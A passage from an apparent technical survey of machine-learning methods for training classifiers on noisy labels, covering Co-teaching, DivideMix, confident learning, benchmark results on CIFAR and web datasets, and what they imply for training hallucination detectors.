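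The theorem assumes a classifier of limited complexity. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not carry over to training a large network end to end, because such a network often memorises the label errors. They recommend extracting features with a model trained without the noisy labels, then fitting a linear classifier to those features. Hallucination probes already have this design. However, the theorem still does not directly apply to them, because it concerns the classifier that disagrees least with the noisy labels, while a probe minimises a logistic loss. Long and Servedio's construction shows that the resulting classifiers can differ greatly.

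More recent theory still needs assumptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, list what a dozen earlier methods require, such as a known transition matrix, a clean subset or a strong pretrained feature extractor. Their method gives less weight to examples whose recorded label is implausible according to the classifier, and they prove a bound that holds for arbitrary label noise. But the bound includes a term for the shift between the noisy and clean distributions, which more labels from the same source would not shrink.

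### Detection from true statements alone

Another line of theory concerns the kinds of examples a hallucination detector needs, rather than error rates. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, represent each possible state of the world as a set of true statements. The real set is one of a known list. They represent the language model as the set of everything it can output, and it hallucinates if any of those outputs is outside the real set. The detector receives true statements one at a time. It can also check whether any statement belongs to a given set on the list and whether the model would output that statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, its verdict on whether the model hallucinates is always correct.

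They prove that a detector can do this only if it could also work out, from true statements alone, which set on the list contains exactly the true statements. Results from the 1960s to 1980s on learning languages from examples show that this is impossible for most lists. A classic example is the list made up of every finite set of statements plus the set of all statements. Suppose that the model can output every statement, so that it hallucinates unless all statements are true. Suppose also that the detector sees one true statement over and over. If that were the only true statement, the model would be hallucinating, so a successful detector must eventually say so. A second statement is then added, and the two are repeated until the detector again says that the model is hallucinating. Then a third is added, and so on. If every statement is eventually added this way, all of them are true and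 the model never hallucinates. Yet the detector has said infinitely many times that the model is hallucinating, so it never settles on the correct answer.

Detecting hallucinations becomes possible when the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. If it sees every statement with a correct label, it can check whether the model would output any statement labelled false. A model that hallucinates has at least one false output, which the detector eventually finds among the labelled statements. The detector never flags a model that does not hallucinate. This strategy works for every countable collection of possible worlds.

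The theorem concerns a harder task than most detectors perform. It requires a verdict on the whole model that is eventually free of error, while a practical detector scores individual answers and can be useful with an AUROC of 0.80. The theorem also does not specify how many negative examples a detector needs. The strategy depends completely on correct labels. If even one true statement is labeled "false" and the model can output it, the detector will wrongly flag a sound model forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection is still possible when the negative examples are noisy.

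## Experiments with deliberately injected label errors

To measure the harm of wrong labels, researchers usually take a dataset with reliable labels, corrupt a chosen share of the training labels, train a classifier on the result, and score it on test examples with unchanged labels. Only the training labels differ between runs, so the wrong labels must cause any drop in test accuracy. Researchers can also check whether a method finds the labels they corrupted.

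Nearly all of these experiments use small images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, such as cat, deer and truck, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in 100 classes. Many experiments add symmetric noise, which spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes. Others change labels only between similar classes, for example from deer to horse, to imitate human mistakes.

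### Networks can fit random labels

Some guarantees for learning from noisy labels assume a classifier too simple to memorise its training set. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that large networks are far from meeting this assumption. The researchers gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label. A network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on those labels, but scored 9.8% on the test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the correct labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training set, but scored 86% on the test set. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

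*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it was surprising that large networks could fit random labels. One explanation for their success on new data was that training confines them to fairly simple rules, and a network confined in that way would have had low training accuracy on random labels.

The usual safeguards against overfitting did not stop networks from memorising random labels. Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With such safeguards, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted all the training labels, both correct and random, and test error rose steadily with the share randomised. The networks evidently learned something from the remaining correct labels while memorising the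 wrong ones.

### Regular patterns come first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. Dropout slowed the memorising with little loss of accuracy on real data, so it can delay the problem but does not prevent it.

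A simple example shows why a network can learn from the correct labels before it memorises the wrong ones. Suppose that 60% of the dog photographs in a training set are labelled "dog" and 40% are labelled "cat". An untrained network gives both labels a probability of 0.5, so every photograph has equal influence on training, and the network learns to predict "dog" from features that all dogs share because most of the labels are correct. As the predicted probability of "dog" rises, the influence of each correctly labelled photograph falls and that of each mislabelled one grows. At 0.6 the total influence of the two groups is equal (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6), and the shared features cannot reduce the loss any further. The network can then reduce it only by memorising, using features peculiar to single photographs.

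Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, prove that even a linear classifier learning to separate two clusters of points first becomes more accurate on the mislabelled points, then eventually memorises every wrong label. The proof requires compact clusters and almost as many features as examples. With 20% of the labels wrong, the number of features must be between 80% and 100% of the number of examples. A hallucination probe that reads 4,096 activations and trains on 5,000 answers would be in that range, although real activations don't form two neat clusters.

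The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means ending training before the model starts to memorise wrong labels. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reports results for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels replaced at random. Test accuracy was 79.4% after the best epoch (one pass through the training data) but averaged only 57.9% over the last ten epochs. With 80% of the labels replaced, the corresponding figures were 62.9% and 26.1%. Early stopping could therefore avoid much of the loss if the developer knows when to stop.

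### Holding the network to its early predictions

Early stopping also ends learning from the correct labels. Liu and colleagues propose early-learning regularization, which lets training continue but penalises the network for abandoning its earlier predictions. For each image, the algorithm keeps a running average **t** of the predicted class probabilities **p**. The loss for that image is

−ln q + λ ln(1 − **p**·**t**),

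where q is the probability the network gives to the recorded label and λ sets the strength of the second term. The product **p**·**t** is large when the current and past predictions agree, which lowers the loss.

Suppose the running average for a dog photograph is 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and the current prediction is 0.8 and 0.2. If the recorded label is wrongly "cat", cross-entropy pushes the "dog" score down with a strength of 0.8. With λ = 1, the added term pushes it up with a strength of 0.49, leaving a net downward push of 0.31. If the recorded label is correctly "dog", cross-entropy pushes the score up with a strength of 0.2, and the added term increases this to 0.69. Correct labels therefore keep their influence after the network has learned them, unlike in ordinary training.

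On CIFAR-10, adding this term to the loss raised test accuracy from 81.9% to 89.2% with 40% symmetric noise, and from 53.8% to 73.9% with 80%. When 40% of labels were moved between similar classes, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 90.1%, whereas generalized cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate symmetric noise, reached only 76.7%. The method relies on the network's early predictions being right. If the network at first mistakes an unusual dog for a cat, the added term works against the correct label.

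### Bootstrapped targets

An older method changes the label that the network learns from. Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, blend the recorded label with the network's own current prediction. Their "hard" version minimises

−Σₖ [βtₖ + (1 − β)zₖ] ln qₖ,

where the sum runs over the classes, tₖ is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others, qₖ is the predicted probability of class k, and zₖ is 1 for the class with the highest predicted probability and 0 for the others. The "soft" version uses qₖ in place of zₖ, which amounts to ordinary training with an extra penalty on uncertain predictions. On MNIST, β = 0.8 worked best for the hard version and 0.95 for the soft one.

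Reed and colleagues swapped the digit labels of a varying share of MNIST images according to a fixed scheme. Hard bootstrapping did much better than ordinary training, while soft bootstrapping did only slightly better. On photographs of facial expressions, whose labels are partly subjective, hard bootstrapping raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%.

The formula suggests a limit to what bootstrapping can do in a large network. If a dog photograph is labelled "cat" and the network predicts "dog", β = 0.8 gives a target of 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", so training still moves the prediction toward "cat". Once "cat" passes 50%, z also switches to "cat" and the target becomes 100% "cat". Bootstrapping with this β therefore slows the memorising of a wrong label but does not stop it. With β below one half, the network would keep its prediction of "dog", but it would also keep its own mistakes. Reed and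 colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend a balance.

### Small-loss selection

If a network fits correct labels first, the mislabelled examples have larger losses than most others for a while. Small-loss selection therefore trains only on the examples with the smallest losses. *MentorNet* (2017) introduced a second network that learns which examples the main network should train on. When there is no clean data to learn from, the second network follows a fixed rule, such as preferring examples with small losses.

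Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, point out that errors accumulate when a network's own losses determine its training data. Once a mislabelled example gets through, the network learns the wrong label, so the example's loss falls and it gets through again. Their method uses two networks with the same design but different random starting weights:

1. Take a batch of 128 images and compute every image's loss under each network.
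2. List the images with the smallest losses under network A, and make a separate list for network B.
3. Update A using B's list, and update B using A's list.
4. Repeat with the next batch. Over the first ten epochs, reduce the share of images on each list from 100% to 1 − ε, where ε is the noise rate.

The lists initially include every example because the networks memorise little at first and their losses are not yet informative. Exchanging lists helps because the two networks make partly different mistakes, so an example that one network wrongly selects may still have a high loss under the other.

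The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs. Under pair flipping, all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Hard bootstrapping | MentorNet (fixed rule) | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 76.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50% symmetric | 48.9% | 50.7% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45% pair flipping | 49.5% | 50.1% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

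Exchanging the lists made the most difference under pair flipping. Forward correction, which adds the estimated noise to the predictions, was the best method at 20% noise, with 84.6% accuracy, but under 45% pair flipping its accuracy was 6.6%, worse than guessing. Han and colleagues attribute this to the method relying on an accurate transition matrix, which it had to estimate from a network trained on the noisy labels.

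### Correct labels that selection discards

A large loss can mean that the label is wrong or that the example is hard. In an invented example, 20 of 100 answers in a hallucination detector's training set are mislabelled, and the losses are the cross-entropy of the partly trained detector.

| Answers | Recorded label | Number | Probability of recorded label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sound answers | Sound (correct) | 64 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
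| Subtle hallucinations | Sound (wrong) | 4 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Common hallucinations | Hallucinated (correct) | 8 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Common hallucinations | Sound (wrong) | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Sound answers about long passages | Sound (correct) | 4 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Invented citations | Hallucinated (correct) | 4 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Ordinary sound answers | Hallucinated (wrong) | 12 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

A developer who knows the noise rate keeps the 80 answers with the smallest losses, which are in the first four rows. This removes 12 of the 20 wrong labels and halves the noise rate to 10%. It also removes eight correct labels, including every invented citation. The detector then has no examples of invented citations to learn from, so their losses are likely to stay high and selection will keep excluding them.

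The selection also shifts the balance between the classes. The 80 remaining answers include 16 hallucinations, but only eight of these are labelled "hallucinated", so the detector will learn to flag too few. A stricter cut makes this worse, since keeping only 68 answers would leave none with that label. Selecting within each recorded class would help, because the 12 answers with the smallest losses among the 24 labelled "hallucinated" are the 12 correctly labelled ones. But the developer would have to know that half of those 24 labels are wrong.

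Researchers have observed similar effects with images. Mao, Peng and Gu (2026), in *Holistic Reliability Propagation*, cite earlier work which found that small-loss selection favours easy classes and leaves the training set unbalanced. Liu and colleagues add that the selected examples teach the network little, because it already predicts their labels well. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) recounts the argument that if an example's features occur only once in the training set, a network must memorise the example to classify it correctly. Preventing all memorisation would therefore cause the network to misclassify rare examples that are correctly labelled.

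Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, use trends in the predictions to try to recover the hard examples. They found that the probability of the recorded label usually rises faster than that of any other class only when the label is correct, even if the loss is still high. After every epoch, their method measures the gap in probability between the recorded class and each other class. It accepts an example if a statistical test finds that all the gaps tend to grow. An invented citation whose recorded label has a probability of only 0.15 could pass this test if that probability had been rising steadily. Adding the test to existing selection methods improved their accuracy on several image datasets.

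### DivideMix, step by step

Co-teaching discards a suspect image along with its label. DivideMix keeps the image and discards only the label, which turns the problem into semi-supervised learning, or learning from a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples. Like Co-teaching, it trains two networks, A and B:

1. **Warm up.** Train both networks on all the data for a few epochs (ten for CIFAR-10).
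2. **Fit the losses.** Compute every training image's loss under A. Fit a mixture of two bell curves to these losses, one for small losses and one for large ones. The probability w that an image belongs to the small-loss curve serves as the probability that its label is correct.
3. **Divide.** Put images with w of at least 0.5 in a labelled set, and the others in an unlabelled set without their labels. Use A's division to train B, and B's division to train A.
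4. **Refine the labels that remain.** Replace each label **y** in the labelled set with w**y** + (1 − w)**p**, where **p** is the prediction of the network in training and w comes from the other network.
5. **Guess the missing labels.** Give each unlabelled image a pseudo-label, the average of both networks' predictions.
6. **Mix and train.** Sharpen the targets from steps 4 and 5 to make them more decisive, blend random pairs of images together with their targets, and train on the blends. Repeat from step 2 in the next epoch.

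Suppose an image is labeled "cat" with w = 0.7, and the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.3 and "dog" 0.7. The refined target for "cat" is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79, which leaves 0.21 for "dog". Sharpening squares both numbers and rescales them to sum to 1, giving 0.93 and 0.07.

Li and colleagues compared DivideMix with ordinary training and with Co-teaching+, a successor to Co-teaching, on CIFAR-10. The table gives average test accuracy over the last ten epochs, with the best epoch's accuracy in brackets.

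| Labels replaced at random | Ordinary training | Co-teaching+ | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82.7% (86.8%) | 88.2% (89.5%) | 95.7% (96.1%) |
| 50% | 57.9% (79.4%) | 84.1% (85.7%) | 94.4% (94.6%) |
| 80% | 26.1% (62.9%) | 45.5% (67.4%) | 92.9% (93.2%) |
| 90% | 16.8% (42.7%) | 30.1% (47.9%) | 75.4% (76.0%) |

These noise levels overstate the share of wrong labels. The replacement label can be any of the ten classes, so about one replaced label in ten is the same as the original. At "80%" noise, 72% of the labels are wrong, and the correct label (28%) is still much more common than any single wrong one (8%). Han and colleagues excluded the original label and used a different network, so their figures are not directly comparable.

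Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that most of the improvement comes from the semi-supervised training rather than the exchange between networks. At 50% noise, a single network that divided its own data still reached 93.3% accuracy. Refining the labels mattered more when the errors were systematic. With 40% of labels moved between similar classes, removing this step lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 86.3%.

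Systematic errors also interfere with step 2. The networks learn them so quickly during the warm-up that nearly all losses approach zero, and the two curves can no longer separate correct labels from wrong ones. When Li and colleagues expect this kind of noise, they penalise confident predictions during the warm-up.

### Comparable tests in 2026

Little room for improvement remains on CIFAR-10, but methods still differ widely in their results on CIFAR-100. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists results for recent methods, including its own add-on, TRACE. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, the best score is 96.6%, compared with 94.4% for DivideMix. On CIFAR-100, the best score is 74.2% with 80% symmetric noise, compared with 59.6% for DivideMix, and 78.1% with 40% pair flipping, compared with 52.3%.

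Fan and Li also point out that many of these methods trust the network's pseudo-label more whenever they trust the recorded label less, although the network learned from the same wrong labels. They took mislabelled CIFAR-10 images at 50% symmetric noise and measured whether each image's internal features were closer to the average for its recorded class or for its correct one. The features were closer to the recorded class for 29.0% of the images in the first block of layers and for 99.7% in the last block, which feeds the prediction. Pseudo-labels from such a network can repeat the errors they are supposed to correct.

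TRACE scores the pseudo-label separately, using the network's confidence in it, so training can give little weight to both labels when neither looks reliable. This raised the average accuracy of four existing methods by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points. The gain is modest, perhaps because a network can be confident about an error it has memorised.

### Tuning with clean labels

Many of these methods are presented as needing no clean labels for training, but their developers may still have used some for tuning. For example, some report accuracy at the best epoch, which can only be identified with clean labels. Liu and colleagues noticed this practice in their rivals' results and scored an extended version of their own method by both best-epoch accuracy and a stricter measure. At 90% noise, the scores were 78.7% and 75.2%, respectively.

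Developers may also not know the noise rate. Co-teaching uses it to decide how many examples to drop, and Han and colleagues tested what happens when the setting is wrong. On MNIST with 45% pair flipping, dropping a share equal to the true noise rate gave 87.6% accuracy. Dropping half that share lowered accuracy to 66.7%, and dropping 1.5 times that share lowered it to 69.5%, but dropping 1.25 times that share raised it to 97.9%. DivideMix also needs adjusting, since Li and colleagues used a small validation set to choose how much weight to give the unlabelled images at each noise level.

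Noisy validation labels may be good enough. Suppose 45% of the held-out labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. A network with a true accuracy of a then agrees with a fraction 0.55a + 0.05(1 − a) = 0.05 + 0.5a of the recorded labels. The two accuracies for ordinary training at 50% replacement, 79.4% and 57.9%, would be measured as 44.7% and 34.0%. A few thousand noisy labels would easily be enough to detect that difference, so a developer could stop training at roughly the right time. Distinguishing two settings that differ by one point would take many more labels.

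This reply is much weaker for systematic errors. Under 45% pair flipping, a network that always predicts the correct class agrees with 55% of the recorded labels, and one that always predicts the wrong partner class agrees with 45%.

Zou and Xia (2026) try to remove the need for tuning in *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision*. Their method, for data that combine images, text or sound, selects examples without needing a noise rate, a preset threshold or clean examples. It finds a characteristic direction for each class in the network's internal features and keeps only the examples that align better with the direction of their recorded class than with that of any other class. The supporting theory assumes that errors depend only on the correct class and that most labels within each recorded class are correct.

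*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) uses selection without human training labels to distinguish exploding stars and other brief events from camera artefacts. The researchers inserted 51,550 usable artificial events into telescope images and labelled all 43,607 real detections "bogus", knowing that some were genuine. They then trained a classifier on these labels using a version of Co-teaching adapted to errors in only one class. They still had to inspect objects by hand to evaluate the result, and 306 of those objects made up the final test set.

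Mao and colleagues instead take a small clean set from the validation data and use it openly in training, so their results should be compared only with those of other methods that have trusted labels.

### Why the noise rate is not enough

Two datasets with the same noise rate can differ greatly in difficulty. With ten classes and 50% symmetric noise, half of the images in a class have the correct label, and each wrong label appears on fewer than 6%. Under 45% pair flipping, 55% have the correct label and 45% share a single wrong one, which is why pair flipping was harder for the fixed-rule MentorNet even though fewer labels were wrong. A hallucination detector has only two classes, so every error assigns the same wrong label, as in pair flipping. The results at 80% and 90% noise therefore don't carry over to it, because with two classes such rates would make the recorded label wrong far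 more often than right.

Injected errors also follow whatever rule the researcher programs. In most experiments, researchers pick images at random to mislabel, so a wrong label usually conflicts with what the network has learned from similar images, and its loss is high. A person or an LLM judge is more likely to mislabel examples that resemble another class. The network may fit those errors easily, like the subtle hallucinations in the example above, and small-loss selection will then keep them. Some researchers now simulate errors that depend on the image, but even these may be easier to handle than real ones. In Fan and Li's list of CIFAR-10 results, DivideMix scored 95.1% with 40% simulated errors of this kind and 89.2% with labels from crowd workers, about 40% of which were wrong.

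## Experiments with naturally occurring label errors

Real label errors are harder to study than injected ones because researchers rarely know which labels are wrong. To get around this, one group paid people to label images whose correct labels were already known, and another paid people to check labels taken from the web.

### Crowd workers' errors

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created CIFAR-10N by paying 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images. Three workers labelled each image, each earning three cents for ten images. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote lowered this to 9.0%. CIFAR-10N also includes a "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, and 40.2% of its labels are wrong.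 For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each CIFAR-100 image, and 40.2% of those labels were also wrong.

The workers mostly confused similar classes, often in one direction, preferring "automobile" to "truck" and "horse" to "deer". In CIFAR-100N they chose "man" more than 750 times, although it is the official label of only 500 images. Some of the extra images show a man holding a flatfish and have the official label "flatfish", so both labels are correct.

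Different workers also tended to make the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the wrong classes, a majority vote would have left about 6% of the labels wrong instead of 9%.

Describing confusion between classes with a transition matrix requires assuming that all images in a class are equally likely to be mislabeled. To test this assumption, Wei and colleagues divided each class into five clusters of similar images and compared the errors across clusters. In nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the errors differed from simulated class-conditional ones by more than chance would explain. In CIFAR-100N this was true of about half the classes, but the clusters there averaged 100 images, so the test could have missed smaller differences. Human errors were therefore instance-dependent even on a task as simple as naming the object in a photograph.

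### Which methods changed places

Wei and colleagues then injected errors into CIFAR-10 using the transition matrix of the human labels and trained the same type of network on both versions. The table gives test accuracy for the "worst" set.

| Method | Simulated errors | Human errors | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 77.7% | −9.0 |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% | −7.1 |
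| Generalized cross-entropy | 87.1% | 80.7% | −6.5 |
| Co-teaching | 85.7% | 83.8% | −1.9 |
| Early-learning regularization | 81.9% | 83.6% | +1.6 |
| DivideMix | 93.6% | 92.6% | −1.0 |

Wei and colleagues tested 18 methods on both simulated and human label errors. DivideMix came first on both. Co-teaching was slightly worse than ordinary training with simulated errors but six points better with human errors. Early-learning regularization rose from last place with simulated errors to sixth with human errors. Forward correction scored seven points lower with human errors, which is unsurprising because it applies one transition matrix to every image.

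The "worst" set exaggerates the problem because it deliberately collects mistakes, but the pattern also appears in one worker's labels. Ordinary training and Co-teaching both scored 91.0% with simulated errors. With human errors, ordinary training fell to 85.0% and Co-teaching to 90.3%. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of error gave similar results, usually within about a point of each other. Perhaps its 100 classes are narrow enough that an image's class accounts for most of what makes it confusing.

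Human labelling errors did more harm on CIFAR-10 because networks memorised them more easily. A truck that a person mistakes for a car probably looks like a car, so the network can fit the wrong label without learning many features specific to that image.

### Errors from web searches

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, studied labels from image search. They searched Google for images matching the classes of two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 varied classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). They then asked three to five people whether each of 212,588 images fitted its label, collecting about 800,000 judgements. Finally, they replaced up to 80% of the original training images with wrongly labelled web images and compared the results with those from symmetric noise at the same rates.

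The web errors reduced accuracy less than the symmetric errors did. With ordinary training from scratch, accuracy on Mini-ImageNet averaged 64.9% with web errors and 58.3% with symmetric errors across ten noise levels. On Stanford Cars, the averages were 77.7% and 53.8%.

But the web errors were also harder to remedy. Jiang and colleagues' method, MentorMix, trains on blends of images and favours those with small losses. On Mini-ImageNet with half the labels wrong, it raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points under symmetric noise but only 2.4 under web noise. On Stanford Cars, when training started from a pretrained network, small-loss selection with MentorNet gained 5.9 points under symmetric noise but 0.2 under web noise. Tuning weight decay alone gained about two points under both kinds of noise, which was more than MentorNet gained under web noise.

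Early stopping also lost most of its benefit under web noise, because accuracy fell much less after its peak than it did under symmetric noise. On Stanford Cars, accuracy hardly fell at all. Starting from a network pretrained on clean data was more useful, raising average accuracy on Stanford Cars with web noise from 77.7% to 82.4%.

Differences in both the comparisons and the errors may explain why human errors did more harm than simulated ones, while web errors did less. Wei and colleagues compared human errors with simulated errors that had the same transition matrix, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared web errors with symmetric flips. Many of the wrong web images show something outside the dataset's classes, so they probably do little to make a network confuse two classes on which it will be tested, as a truck labelled "automobile" does. A mislabelled answer in a hallucination dataset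 is like the truck, because every answer belongs to one of the two classes.

Clothing1M, a common test of real label noise, has about a million photographs of clothes in 14 classes. A program labelled them from the surrounding text on web pages, and about 38% of the labels are wrong. MentorMix reached 74.3% accuracy after training only on these labels. Since most of the images have no verified label, researchers can use Clothing1M to rank methods but not to measure how their accuracy changes with the noise rate.

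### Confident learning, step by step

Instead of training around wrong labels, a developer can try to find them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, propose a method that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the data into parts (they use four). For each part, train a classifier on the others and record its predictions. These predictions are "out-of-sample", meaning that the classifier has not seen the labels it is helping to check.
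2. Give each class a threshold, which is the average probability that the classifier assigns to that class among the examples labelled with it.
3. Presume that an example belongs to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave the example out. The resulting table of counts, with recorded labels as rows and presumed classes as columns, is the "confident joint".
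4. Scale up each row to the full number of examples with that recorded label. The table now estimates how many labels of each kind are wrong.
5. Prune the suspects and train a new classifier on the rest, with extra weight for classes that lost examples.

In an invented dataset, 700 answers have the label "sound" and 300 have the label "hallucinated".

| Recorded label | Answers | Predicted probability of "hallucinated" | Presumed class |
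|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 520 | 0.10 | Sound |
| Sound | 140 | 0.40 | None |
| Sound | 40 | 0.80 | Hallucinated |
| Hallucinated | 160 | 0.90 | Hallucinated |
| Hallucinated | 60 | 0.40 | None |
| Hallucinated | 80 | 0.15 | Sound |

The thresholds are 0.80, the average probability of "sound" among answers labelled "sound", and 0.60, the average probability of "hallucinated" among answers labelled "hallucinated". The confident joint has the rows (520, 40) and (80, 160). It leaves out a fifth of each group, so scaling multiplies both rows by 1.25, giving (650, 50) and (100, 200). The estimated noise rate is 150 in 1,000, or 15%. Of an estimated 250 real hallucinations, the labeller missed 50 (20%), and it wrongly flagged 100 of an estimated 750 sound answers (13%).

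The simplest form of pruning removes the 120 answers whose presumed class contradicts their label. Another form, "prune by class", removes as many answers from each labelled class as are estimated to be mislabelled, starting with those whose labels are least plausible. This removes 50 answers labelled "sound" and 100 labelled "hallucinated". The remaining answers labelled "sound" then get a weight of 750/650 ≈ 1.15, and those labelled "hallucinated" get a weight of 250/200 = 1.25.

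The thresholds prevent labels from being flagged just because the classifier is unsure about their class. A rule that flagged every label with a probability below one half would also have flagged the labels of the 60 hallucinated answers, which had a probability of 0.40.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that confident learning can identify exactly which labels are wrong even when the predicted probabilities are somewhat inaccurate, but the proof assumes class-conditional noise. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 65% of the sound answers about long passages. A classifier that has learned the judge's errors gives all of these sound answers a probability of about 0.65 for "hallucinated", which is above the threshold of 0.60. Confident learning then keeps the answers that the judge wrongly flagged and prunes the ones it labelled correctly.

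### Errors in well-known test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to look for label errors in ten popular datasets. They showed flagged examples to five Mechanical Turk workers each, along with the recorded label, the label the classifier preferred, and clear examples of both classes. The workers could choose either label, both or neither. The recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose it. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples.

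| Dataset | Flags checked | Confirmed | Share confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |

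The average error rate over the ten datasets was at least 3.3%. The true rate could be higher, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm did not flag. But the figure also includes examples on which the workers disagreed. Of the 725 confirmed cases in IMDB, a majority chose the opposite label in only 173, or 0.7% of the test set, and no label won a majority in the other 552. For ImageNet, a majority preferred the proposed label in 1,428 cases, about half of those confirmed.

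Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models agreed with the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and with the corrected labels less often. They had evidently learned the systematic errors that the training and test labels share. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that ResNet-18, a small network, would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%. A developer whose dataset is noisier than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model by relying on uncorrected test labels. Audits of hallucination datasets have also found label errors.

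### How well detectors of label errors work

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, October 2025) compared 25 ways of finding wrong labels in 17 settings. Each method ranks the training examples from most to least suspicious. The researchers assumed that an expert then checks the most suspicious examples, as many as there are wrong labels. They measured the percentage of wrong labels that the expert would not see, which would be 0% for a perfect method.

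| Dataset and noise rate | Loss in last epoch | Averaged margin | Frequency of disagreement | Confident learning (prune by class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair flipping | 13.3% | 6.1% | 5.6% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% (majority vote) | 33.9% | 23.4% | 23.8% | 37.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% ("worst") | 15.8% | 12.6% | 12.8% | 16.5% |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 38.4% |
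| Food-101N (web photographs), 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% | 33.4% | 44.7% |

Co-teaching and DivideMix use signals like the loss in the last epoch. The averaged margin, which Pickler and colleagues call MeanProb-LM, was the most reliable choice overall. It averages an example's predicted probabilities over all the epochs of one ordinary training run, then compares the averages for the recorded class and the most probable other class on a logarithmic scale. The frequency of disagreement is the share of epochs in which the network predicted a class other than the recorded one.

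No detector was best in every test. The averaged margin was best on CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M, while the averaged probability of the recorded class did slightly better on Food-101N, missing 33.1% of the label errors. A clustering method was best under pair flipping on CIFAR-10 and on several small tables of numerical data, but did badly elsewhere. The margin helps when a class is likely to be confused with one other class. With only two classes, both measures rank the examples identically because the two probabilities always add up to 1. For a hallucination dataset with two classes, any advantage would have to come from the averaging.

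All the detectors in the table did worse on the majority-vote labels than on the "worst" set. Wrong labels are rarer in the majority-vote set, so a random check would find fewer of them. They are also harder to spot, since a majority vote usually goes wrong on images that misled at least two of the three workers.

On Food-101N, confident learning missed 33.6% of the errors and the averaged margin missed 23.9% when both methods flagged as many examples as confident learning itself proposed. The benchmark's fixed number of flags therefore does not fully explain confident learning's weaker results. Cross-validation was usually not worth the extra training, because each classifier learns from less data and the classifiers' probabilities may not be comparable. It did help some single-epoch detectors when the network had memorised many wrong labels.

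### Tuning a detector without clean labels

A detector's quality depends on how well the underlying network is trained. For Clothing1M and Food-101N, Pickler and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of epochs and similar settings by accuracy on held-out labels that were just as noisy as the training labels. They had first tuned on clean labels for the datasets with injected errors, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

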